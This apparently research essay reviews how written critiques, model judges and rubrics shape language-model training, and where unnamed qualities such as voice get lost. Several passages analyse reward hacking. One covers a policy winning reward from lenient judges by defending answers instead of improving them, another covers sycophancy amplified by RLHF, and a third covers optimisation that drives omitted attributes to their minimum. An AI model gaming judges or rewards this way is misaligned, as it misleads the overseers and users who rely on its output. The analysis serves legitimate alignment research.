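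It isn't clear that selective critiques are better for the photographer. When four model judges compared model and human critiques of the same photographs, all four usually rated the frontier models' critiques more useful than the human ones. They disagreed about the smaller models. GPT-4o preferred two of those models' critiques to the human ones in 73% and 81% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 preferred them in 9% to 12%. All of these ratings came from models, so they can't show which critiques would have helped a photographer most.

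For legibility bias, the study suggests a problem of emphasis rather than omission. These model critics rarely skip a quality that has a common name, but they may give composition a sentence whether it ruins the photograph or hardly matters. A policy trained on such comments would have trouble learning which qualities matter.

### Judging with and without written reasoning

People's ratings of jam got worse when they wrote down reasons first. Several studies have compared model judges with and without written reasoning, and the results depend on the task.

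Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested the same models with and without reasoning, so differences in general ability can't explain the results. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding, where a judge can check each step. For safety and factual knowledge, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the individual cases the researchers read, reasoning hurt when it introduced irrelevant considerations, which is roughly what Wilson and Schooler thought had happened to the jam tasters.

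The closest equivalent of the jam experiment for models is *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which trained judges on 43,827 pairs of short stories from Reddit, using votes to determine which story readers had liked more. The best judges gave a verdict without explaining it and agreed with readers on 78% of new pairs. Judges trained to write out their reasoning first agreed on 72%.

That is a substantial loss, but reasoning itself may not have caused it. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations that these judges learned to imitate, so they were learning one model's reasons for other people's preferences. The judges that reasoned also improved with size, while those that only picked a letter did not, so the gap may shrink further in more capable models. *RMGAP* (2026) found a similar pattern but did not control for the model. A reward model that outputs only a number was slightly more accurate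 on writing than on reasoning tasks (67.7% against 65.9%), while a judge that generates text was less accurate on writing (62.4% against 65.7%). The writing samples were also the longest, which may have contributed to that judge's lower accuracy.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, identified one way reasoning can do harm. A judge asked for a score from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each score. In an invented example, it gives the chair version a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 6, for an average of 5.4. It gives the milk version a 45% chance of a 5, a 35% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of an 8, for an average of 6.3. Milk has the higher average, even though 5 is the most likely score for both. If the judge first writes a sensible paragraph about each opening's weaknesses and then gives each a 5 with near certainty,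 its slight preference for milk disappears.

Wang and colleagues found this narrowing in every setting they measured. When the judges scored answers and the researchers averaged over the probabilities, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. When the judges had to choose the better of two answers directly, explanations mostly helped, especially with smaller models. In the scoring tests, even explanations that mentioned every important quality may have lowered accuracy, because they removed the judge's uncertainty.

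Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, give a reason to keep written criteria. They checked whether judges contradicted themselves, for example by changing their preference when the answers swapped places. Having a judge write its own rubric first reduced such reversals by 16.1% and contradictions across a whole set of preferences by 11.0%. More reasoning also helped a little. Across the 13 models they tested, the more consistent judges generally did better on benchmarks with known answers. Consistency alone doesn't prove better judgement, though, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent.

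Model judges seem to resemble people in this respect. Written reasoning helps most when there is something to check, and the evidence that it harms judgements of taste comes largely from one study of Reddit stories.

### Explanations that make a judge more lenient

An explanation can also change its reader's judgement. Saunders and colleagues asked people to look for flaws in summaries, some of which contained a deliberate, well-hidden error. People who saw model-written critiques found the error 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone. A critique like this points to a particular flaw, which the reader can check against the passage.

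Explanations that defend an answer can have the opposite effect. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They used 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, and varied only the explanation accompanying each answer.

When shown no explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. An ordinary justification lowered that rate by 12.7 percentage points, step-by-step reasoning by 13.8, and arguments written with persuasion techniques by 12.5. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, about 12% instead of 23.3%. Their overall accuracy therefore fell by less than 2 points, and a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the change.

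Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its willingness to accept answers in general. If $W$ is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and $R$ is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

$$d' = z(W) - z(R), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(W) + z(R)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means more leniency. With an ordinary justification, the $d'$ calculated from average rejection rates rises from about 0.54 to 0.61, and $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges became much more lenient but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers found the same pattern when they analyzed each judge separately.

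Generic text that only looked like an explanation made judges very slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Judges therefore seem to become more lenient only when the explanation argues for the particular answer. This happened even on easy questions, which the judges could answer correctly 93% of the time on their own. Persuasive explanations reduced their rejection of wrong answers on these questions from 84% to 77%. The effect was largest in the open-source models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when given an explanation, although GPT-5.6 Luna became more lenient on a separate set of images.

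*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) likewise found, in a text-only setting, that judges responded to both the fluency and the truth of the reasoning. Checking a chain of reasoning can be harder than checking the answer, so a judge that can't answer the question correctly may also be unable to detect a bad argument for an answer.

Greater leniency need not distort training, since raising every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. But if some explanations are more plausible than others, a policy could earn reward by defending its answers well instead of improving them. Stories have no answer key, so a judge has even less basis for rejecting a fluent explanation of why a cold, silent house suits a character's grief.

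Two of the prompts that Cai and colleagues tried made judges stricter about wrong answers. Telling the judge to decide conservatively raised its rejection rate by 25% relative to the rate with explanations alone, and having it answer the question itself first raised it by 13%. The benefit varied widely between models. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points, but slightly lowered InternVL3.5-8B's.

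## How a written critique changes a model

An explanation can sway a judge that reads it, but a policy learns nothing lasting just from reading text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, which training adjusts to make particular pieces of text more or less likely. To train on a critique, a developer therefore needs a rule for which text to make more or less likely, and by how much. Researchers have tried several rules, which differ in how they affect a quality that the critique doesn't mention.

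Suppose a policy has written this for a town newsletter:

> Shops live on people who walk past the window. So the council should close Mill Street to cars on Saturdays.

A critic comments, "The argument skips a step." That's fair, because the draft never explains why closing the street would bring more people past the windows. The critic doesn't mention that the first sentence is plain and sounds like a person talking. Now take two rewrites that both fill the gap. Call the first one the pavement version:

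> Shops depend on people walking past their windows. People don't stroll along Mill Street with lorries close beside them, so the council should close it to cars on Saturdays.

And the other the footfall version:

> Shops depend on footfall, and pedestrianisation is associated with more of it. The council should therefore close Mill Street to cars on Saturdays.

The critic's complaint no longer applies to either, but only the pavement version keeps the voice.

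### Rewriting and imitating

The simplest rule is to have a model act on the critique and then train the policy to copy the result. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tried this on summaries of Reddit posts. They wrote comments on 100 summaries by a large language model, and the model produced 20 rewrites of each summary. They kept the rewrite whose meaning was closest to the comment, according to a numerical comparison of the two texts, and trained GPT-3 on the 100 rewrites they had kept. That last step maximises

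$$\log \pi(y' \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ is the original request, $y'$ is the chosen rewrite and $y'_t$ is its $t$-th token (a word or part of a word).

The critique doesn't appear in this formula. It affects training only through the rewrite, and the policy learns every token of the rewrite with equal weight, whether or not the token relates to the complaint. The method therefore also teaches qualities the critique didn't mention, in whatever form the rewriting model gave them. If that model tends to turn formal when somebody faults its logic, it will produce the footfall version, and the policy will learn to write "retail businesses" although nobody objected to "shops".

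Choosing among the 20 rewrites could make this better or worse. Scheurer and colleagues picked the one most similar to the comment because comments often describe what the improved text should look like. That makes sense for a comment like "mention that she had already apologised". For a comment about argument, similarity might favour the footfall version because "it therefore follows" sounds more like talk about arguments. A follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), used a different scoring method. It suggests that similarity worked well in the first study because the researchers wrote all the comments themselves, while the later comments came from many annotators and varied much more.

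People preferred summaries from the model trained on rewrites to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so this is only modest evidence of improvement. Scheurer and colleagues also checked the rewrites before training. The rewrites took up at least one point from the comment 72% of the time, compared with 15% when the model rewrote without seeing the comment. Nobody measured what happened to the points the comments left out.

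In a preliminary test, researchers gave models sentences containing offensive words, told them to remove particular ones, and counted a rewrite as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly. A model could fail by leaving a word in or by changing anything else. The largest models succeeded 36% to 39% of the time, and the smaller ones less than 9%. Models have improved greatly since 2022, but removing a word is much easier than repairing an argument without changing its tone.

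In the same year, Anthropic had a model write the critiques as well. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then prompted it to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it to remove the harm. They repeated this several times, each time with a principle drawn at random from a short written list, and trained a model on the final rewrites. In its rewritten wifi answer, the model called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

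If one of the principles were about gaps in reasoning, the Mill Street draft might go through several such rounds, and each could change its voice. But Bai and colleagues added a second stage, in which a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles. The researchers mixed its choices with people's choices of the more helpful answer, trained a reward model on the mixture, and then trained the policy against that reward model. People could choose an answer for reasons that no principle mentioned, so training could again favor qualities that nobody had put into words. This can have unwelcome results. In Anthropic's earlier work, people had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation.

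### Learning the second attempt as a first attempt

Imitation gives every chosen rewrite equal weight. Song and colleagues instead used a score to set how strongly the policy copies each one. They wanted the first draft to have the benefit of a critique, since users usually want a good answer without having to criticise a bad one.

The policy receives a request $x_0$ and writes a first attempt $y_0$. A critic model comments on it. The policy then sees the request, its attempt and the comment together, and writes a second attempt $y_1$. Both attempts get a score $R$ for how well they answer the original request. In the method called self-distillation, the software does this $N$ times for each request and gives each second attempt $i$ a weight:

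$$A_i = R_1^i - \bar{R}_0$$

Here $R_1^i$ is the score of that second attempt, and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average score of the $N$ first attempts. The software then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1^i \mid x_0)$$

The last term contains only the original request, so the policy learns to produce the second attempt without having seen the critique.

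Suppose the first attempts at the newsletter item score 0.5 on average, and the pavement and footfall versions both score 0.8. Both get a weight of 0.3, so training reinforces them equally. If the judge also responds to voice and scores them 0.9 and 0.6, the weights become 0.4 and 0.1. A rewrite that fills the gap but scores only 0.4 gets a weight of −0.1, and training makes it less likely even though it did what the critic asked. The critique influences which rewrites the policy tries, but the score determines which ones it learns to produce. Training can therefore reinforce a tacit quality if the judge's score reflects it.

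Comparing second attempts with the average of the first attempts also lets the policy learn from groups in which every second attempt succeeds. A more usual method compares each second attempt with the other second attempts in its group. If critiques are so useful that 95% of second attempts succeed, about 66% of groups of eight will contain only successes. Under the usual method, the attempts in those groups would have identical scores and weights of zero, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

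The policy can also learn habits that the critique doesn't mention and that don't affect the score. Strictly, the update should correct for the policy having written $y_1$ after reading a critique. With that correction, training would not, on average, change a feature of style that had no bearing on the score. But the correction factors were very unstable (on one set of competition problems, the logarithm of the factor for a whole answer averaged 142), and training went better without them. Without the correction, the formula implies that first attempts will drift towards whatever the second attempts have in common, as long as the second attempts score above the first-attempt average. If the policy turns formal whenever it reads a criticism, it will learn the formality along with the missing step.

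Song and colleagues' other method, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the critique. It adds a second goal to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, which is to make the critic's actual words $c_0$ more probable when the policy is asked to comment on $y_0$:

$$\text{maximise} \quad J - \lambda \, \big[ -\log \pi_\theta(c_0 \mid x_0, y_0) \big]$$

$J$ is the expected total score, and $\lambda$ sets how much prediction counts. The policy becomes more likely to comment that the argument in the Mill Street draft skips a step, and slightly less likely to comment on the voice, because the critic didn't. Predicting criticism can improve the policy's own writing because it uses the same parameters for both. Song and colleagues showed, in an idealised version of early training, that predicting comments can change parts of the model's internal representation that rare successes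 barely affect.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a much larger Qwen model as critic. The table shows some results for the Llama model's first attempts, made without a critique. The first two rows give the share of correct answers, and the writing scores run from 1 to 10.

| Test | Before training | Score only | Score, with critiques as context | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
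|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| Short stories (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Mixed writing tasks (WritingBench) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The critiques' content clearly mattered on the puzzles and mathematics. Self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. They didn't report that test for stories, where it would be more informative about unspoken qualities. The story scores also call for some caution because they came from a model judge. A method that only rewrote the policy's instructions, without any training, reached 8.25 on LitBench but scored 5.30 on WritingBench, below the untrained model. Tuning instructions to score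 well with one judge of stories evidently didn't make the model a better writer in general. Self-distillation, however, raised the model's scores on both tests.

The instructions for a second attempt can limit what changes. For mathematics and logic, the prompt has the policy write a new solution and use the critique only for "correctness, clarity, and reasoning". It includes no instruction to preserve what was already good in the first attempt.

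*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division of labour for recommending products. A simulated customer writes a review of each suggested item, and the policy uses the review to suggest another. The main reward is 1 if a suggestion matches the item the real customer went on to choose and 0 otherwise, with an added penalty that is larger for wrong suggestions the policy ranked highly. A review might lead the policy to a fantasy novel the customer would have loved, but if the customer bought something else, the suggestion counts as wrong.

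### Rewards for particular words

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the critique to assign rewards within the answer. GPT-4o writes a critique, then lists phrases in the answer that are good or poor according to that critique. For summaries, it can list at most two of each. Wang and colleagues train a smaller model to do the same and use its lists to set the rewards. Each token in a good phrase gets +1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and all other tokens, between 63% and 70% of the total, get 0.

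A zero here doesn't mean that training leaves the token alone. The method passes later rewards back to earlier tokens, because earlier words help to determine what comes next. In the simplified form that Wang and colleagues use for their analysis, token $t$ gets a total of

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t} \, \delta_k$$

where $\delta_k$ is the reward for token $k$, $T$ is the last token, and $\gamma\lambda$ is a discount, typically about 0.95. Suppose the critic marks only the word "So" in the Mill Street draft, because that is where the argument jumps. Counting each word as one token, "So" gets −1, "window" just before it gets −0.95, and "Shops", nine words earlier, gets −0.63. The plain first sentence takes a good deal of the blame for a flaw that comes after it. The words after "So" get nothing.

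The full method softens this by subtracting a running estimate of the reward still to come, so a word is marked down less if a low reward was already likely. It also applies a penalty at every token for moving away from the original model. A phrase the critique doesn't comment on gets no reward of its own from the critique, but it can still change because of the phrases around it, or stay the same because of the penalty.

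This method handles a comment like "The argument skips a step" poorly, because a missing sentence has no tokens to mark. Wang and colleagues' own example has the same problem. The critique is that a summary omits a character's worry that a manuscript may be rejected, and the phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Those phrases may well have taken up space that the worry needed, but avoiding them won't by itself teach a policy to mention the worry.

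The trained critic also misses many flaws that GPT-4o marks. It found 43% of the poor tokens in summaries and 22% in answers to general questions, so a zero can mean that a flaw went undetected. Even so, the method beat both a single score and revise-and-imitate training in the researchers' tests:

| Training method | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (average pass rate) | General questions (AlpacaEval) |
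|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| Revise and imitate | 0.259 | 62.3% | 30.1 |
| Marked phrases, no written critique first | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6 |
| Marked phrases, with a written critique first | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7 |

ROUGE-L measures how much of a summary's wording appears in the same order in a human-written summary. The last two rows show that writing an explanation first made the marks more useful, the opposite of what happened with the jam tasters. The largest relative drop without the explanation was on general questions rather than code, so the benefit wasn't limited to tasks with checkable answers.

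Wang and colleagues also tried labelling most of the words in each summary. ROUGE-L fell to 0.196, apparently because many of the labels landed on words like "the" and "of". Leaving most words at zero worked much better. But a critic limited to two good phrases may be unable to credit a quality like voice, which is spread thinly over a whole passage.

### Asking for the praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, collect answers and a critic's comments on them. They put each comment in front of the original request and train the model to reproduce the answer, without sorting the comments into good and bad. In effect, the model learns what sort of newsletter item draws the comment "plain and direct, but the argument skips a step". To get a better item, a user puts the desired comment in front of the request, such as "plain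 and direct, and the argument is complete".

With enough data, the trained policy approaches

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x) \cdot p(c \mid x, o)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that wrote the original answers, and $p(c \mid x, o)$ is the chance that the critic would make comment $c$ about answer $o$. A quality that the critic never mentions stays as common as it was in the original model's answers, unless it affects which comments the critic makes. Suppose the original model writes the footfall version four times as often as the pavement version, and the critic is equally likely to call either argument complete. A user who asks for a complete argument will still get the footfall version four times as often. If the critic is twice as likely to call the pavement version complete, because vivid writing makes the step easier to notice, the ratio falls to two to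 one.

The method still uses numbers, despite the paper's title. The researchers show that this ideal policy is also the one that maximises a score, the logarithm of $p(c \mid x, o)$ for the desired comment, with a penalty for straying from the original model. In practice, they also used numerical scores to choose the positive comments for a second stage of training, in which the policy writes answers intended to receive those comments, the critic comments on them, and the policy trains on the results.

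On five mathematics tests, the first stage raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 28.8%, slightly below the 30.4% from training on correct answers alone. After the second stage, accuracy reached 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for standard reinforcement learning with scores from the same critic. The method therefore did about as well as numerical rewards, but these results don't show that the extra content of the comments helped much on these problems.

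The policy followed the comments closely. It got 17.1% of one set of problems right when asked for answers that would earn thoroughly negative comments, and 68.5% when asked for answers that would earn positive ones. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%.

When the desired comments included praise for conciseness, the answers grew steadily shorter in the second stage and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which short answers earn praise for being concise, and training on them produces even shorter answers that earn the same praise. When the researchers filtered out comments about length, answers grew longer instead, which probably helps with mathematics. Conciseness is very easy to name and detect, and naming it in the comments was enough to make the answers keep shrinking. This shrinking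 is the most direct sign of legibility bias among these methods, although the researchers noticed it and removed it with a simple filter.

### Training the critic for results

None of the methods so far gives the critic a reason to look for a better comment. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, train it along with the policy. The policy attempts a problem, the critic comments, and the policy tries again. Both models are rewarded only if the second attempt is correct. If $z$ is the critic's comment, $\phi$ its parameters and $y_1$ the second attempt, the core of the critic's update is

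$$\mathbb{E}\big[ R(x, y_1) \, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(z \mid x, y_0) \big]$$

which makes a comment more likely if a correct answer followed it. The full method adds a term that takes into account how the policy will adapt to the critic.

The critic is rewarded when its comment leads to a better second attempt. It may learn to produce "The argument skips a step", or "Explain why cars keep shoppers away" if that works better. The comment doesn't have to describe the problem well, and one that simply gave the answer would earn the same reward.

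With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the method solved 46.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 39.6% for a policy trained with fixed feedback. The fixed-feedback comparison slightly overstates the benefit of a trained critic, because the fixed feedback shown in the detailed results is generic advice to think carefully and answer correctly, not really a critique. Training both models without the additional term gave 41.8%. The improvement was in revising. Second attempts were 11.4 points more accurate than first attempts, which puts the first attempts at about 35%, no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

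Singh and colleagues tested only problems with checkable answers, where the voice of an explanation doesn't matter. But the reward could in principle be readers' overall preferences between second attempts. Training would then reward the critic for finding words that preserve whatever readers liked about the pavement version, even if no reader could have supplied those words. This is the only one of these methods that could make a critic better at putting a tacit quality into words, though nobody has shown that it does.

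### What a rubric leaves at zero

Some developers use critiques to train a reward model, so the policy again receives only a number. A rubric also produces a number, but from a list of criteria that anyone can read. Gunjal and colleagues' reward is the weighted share of these criteria that an answer meets, so two answers with the same verdict on every criterion get the same reward, even if they differ in qualities that aren't on the list.

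We can turn the critic's comment into a rubric with two items, "the argument includes every step" (weight 2) and "the item ends with a recommendation" (weight 1). The original draft scores 1/3, while the pavement and footfall versions both score 1.

Giving voice a weight of zero in the rubric still doesn't protect it. Suppose the policy writes the original draft 50% of the time, the footfall version 40% and the pavement version 10%, with an average reward of 2/3. In a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, reinforcement learning changes each number in proportion to the answer's frequency times its reward above the average. After one step of size 1, the shares are about 43% for the draft, 46% for footfall and 11% for pavement. The plain first sentence falls from 60% of the policy's output to 54%, although the rubric neither rewards nor penalises it. Some of the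 loss comes from discouraging the draft, which was plain but incomplete. The rest occurs because the footfall version started out more common than the pavement version, and a common answer gets reinforced more often than a rare one with the same reward. If the pavement version had started out more common, this effect would have favoured the plain sentence.

A real model shares its parameters across all its answers, so its behaviour is harder to predict, and experiments are needed to find out what rubric training does in practice. A vaguer criterion, such as "the item reads well", could give some weight to the voice and to any prejudices the verifier has about good prose.

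The table sets out where the voice of the Mill Street draft, which the critic never mentioned, could still influence each kind of training.

| Method | What the comment does | Where an unspoken quality can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Revise and imitate | Guides a rewrite | The rewriting model's habits, the choice among rewrites, and any later training on people's preferences |
| Self-distillation | Guides a second attempt | The score for that attempt, and habits that second attempts share |
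| Feedback modelling | Gives the policy text to predict | The score, and side effects on parameters that writing and criticism share |
| Rewards for marked phrases | Determines which words gain or lose | Rewards passed back from later words, and the penalty for leaving the original model |
| Conditioning on comments | Describes the answer to produce | The original model's habits, and any effect of the quality on what critics say |
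| Trained critic | Guides a second attempt, and changes according to the result | The reward for that attempt, if it reflects the quality |
| Rubric | Becomes one or more weighted criteria | Vague criteria, the verifier's taste, and the policy's starting habits |

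## When rewarding named qualities harms unnamed ones

When a rubric rewarded complete arguments, plain first sentences like the one in the Mill Street draft became rarer, although no criterion mentioned them. Whether an unnamed quality declines depends on how it is related to the named ones and on how strongly training optimizes for the reward.

### Paying teachers for test scores

Economists studied this problem long before it arose in language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills the tests cover and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In a theory with only one task, performance pay gets people to work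 more, but when there are several tasks it also affects how they divide their attention.

Whether paying for test scores harms the unmeasured task, creative thinking, depends on how the two tasks interact. If work on basic skills leaves the teacher less time and energy for creative thinking, the tasks are substitutes, and the payment draws effort away from creative thinking. If teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, they are complements, and the payment encourages both. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best payment therefore gives weaker incentives for test scores when the tasks are substitutes and stronger ones when they are complements.

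In their most striking result, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without those. The best contract then pays a fixed fee with no bonus for speed. This result assumes that attention to one task comes entirely at the expense of the other, and that the builder will willingly do some work without a bonus. A policy's existing ability is roughly comparable to that willingness, because the policy could already write readable prose before anyone used a rubric to reward it.

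Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI and prove that qualities outside the evaluation get less effort than is ideal. They assume the agent has a fixed amount of effort, so effort spent on one quality is taken from the others, though they acknowledge that an unmeasured quality may "free-ride" on a measured one. A quality can also improve and still get less effort than is ideal. A teacher paid for test scores, for example, could teach more creative thinking than last year but less than parents want.

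### Optimising until something runs out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reached a bleaker conclusion. They imagine a robot whose reward covers only some of the things a person cares about. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. To represent limited attention and screen space, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four scores at 100.

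For example, suppose the system starts with scores of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards them, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four scores are 5. But the reward can still grow, so the system keeps shifting resources. If scores can't go below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for diversity and well-being. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

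Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. They need two further conditions to guarantee that the overall result becomes arbitrarily bad. Changing the world too much in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall a long way.

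The proof also assumes that more of any attribute always uses up more of the shared resource, and that the robot never stops early. The first assumption rules out complements, but it is plausible for a writer who has used every available word and can add a missing step only by cutting something else. A policy early in training is probably far from that limit and may be able to improve both its arguments and its voice.

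### Two qualities and two numbers

A toy model can include both possibilities. Let $a$ be the change in a named quality, such as completeness of argument, and $b$ the change in an unnamed one, such as voice. Both start at zero. Readers care about them equally, while the reward gives the unnamed quality a weight of $\lambda$:

$$\text{value} = a + b, \qquad \text{reward} = a + \lambda b, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{a^2 + b^2}{2} + kab$$

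The cost represents how hard the policy is to change. The number $k$, between −1 and 1, determines whether improving one quality makes the other harder or easier to improve.

Training stops where reward minus cost is highest. At that point, a tiny increase in either quality adds as much cost as reward, so

$$1 = a + kb, \qquad \lambda = b + ka$$

Substituting $b = \lambda - ka$ into the first equation gives $a(1 - k^2) = 1 - k\lambda$, and therefore

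$$a = \frac{1 - k\lambda}{1 - k^2}, \qquad b = \frac{\lambda - k}{1 - k^2}$$

| $k$ | $\lambda$ | Named quality, $a$ | Unnamed quality, $b$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

When $k$ is positive, the qualities compete, and rewarding only the named one makes the other worse. When $k$ is zero, the unnamed quality is neglected and stays where it was. When $k$ is negative, the named quality supports the unnamed one, which improves without being rewarded but still falls well short of the 2.00 it would reach if the reward included it.

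The unnamed quality declines only if $\lambda$ is less than $k$. So when $k$ is 0.5, a reward that weights voice at half of what it deserves is enough to prevent a decline.

Writing can also improve overall while its voice declines. The two solutions add up to $(1 + \lambda)/(1 + k)$, which is positive in every row of the table. In the third row, readers lose some voice but gain twice as much completeness. At $k = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0$, training would do net harm only if readers cared more than twice as much about voice as about completeness. They might when reading a short story, but probably not when reading a safety briefing.

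### What k and λ stand for

For a human writer, $k$ could reflect a word limit or limited attention. Researchers on second-language learning disagree about its sign. According to *Effects of Task Complexity and Interaction on L2 Performance*, Skehan holds that demanding tasks force learners to trade complexity against accuracy in their language, while Robinson offers a contrasting account, the Cognition Hypothesis. Kuiken, Mos and Vedder compared the two accounts in *Cognitive task complexity and second language writing performance*, using texts by 62 Dutch students of Italian, and found partial support for Robinson's.

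For a language model, $k$ has a more precise meaning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that when training pursues a reward gently, any behaviour changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward across the original policy's answers to the same request, so a behaviour becomes more common if the answers that already have it tend to score higher. If the two qualities follow a bell-shaped distribution across those answers, then with suitable units the toy model's cost is exactly the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy, and $k$ is the negative of the correlation between the qualities.

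In the Mill Street example, half the policy's answers had a complete argument and 60% were plain. If the two qualities were unrelated, 30% of answers would have had both, but only the pavement version did, and it made up 10%. The correlation is about −0.8, so the two qualities compete strongly. The policy rarely wrote plain, complete arguments, but this doesn't show that they are hard to write, and a different starting policy could have a different $k$.

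Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each request, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of requests. When they sampled many answers from a policy and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those requests and fell on the others. Whether a behaviour scores higher or lower on average therefore appears to predict whether it becomes more or less common, at least when the behaviour is easy to identify.

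In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained models on pairs of qualities with varying weights. In data scored by people, helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in only 2.7% of answer pairs, and training improved both qualities even when helpfulness had most of the weight. Helpfulness and concision conflicted in 77% of answer pairs, and improving one generally worsened the other. Rewarding one quality can therefore help or harm another, depending on the two qualities. Each result comes from a single training run, scored by a reward model.

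The other number, $\lambda$, measures how much an unnamed quality still contributes to the reward. A vague criterion such as "the item reads well" raises $\lambda$, as does mixing in people's holistic preferences. It can also be negative. For example, a verifier that treats plain prose as a sign of careless thinking would penalise the pavement version even if no criterion mentioned plainness.

At $\lambda = 1$ in the toy model, the reward is a single number that steers both qualities in the right proportion. The model therefore doesn't support Wang and Huang's argument that a single overall score covers only one dimension of quality, which would make holistic judgement the worst case. The outcome depends on which qualities affect the score. Even a list of twenty criteria has a $\lambda$ of zero for voice if none of the verdicts depends on voice.

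### Pushing harder

Multiplying the reward by a strength $s$ multiplies both $a$ and $b$ by $s$. More pressure therefore makes a decline larger but can't create one, and in the equal-weight version the value just keeps rising. To get over-optimisation, the toy model needs diminishing returns, so that further gains are worth less and further losses hurt more. Suppose the value is $a + b - 0.1(a^2 + b^2)$, with $k = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0$. Then

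$$\text{value} = 0.67s - 0.22s^2$$

This peaks at 0.5 when $s$ is 1.5 and returns to zero when $s$ is 3. By then the named quality has improved by 4, but the unnamed one has fallen by 2, and readers are no better off than before training.

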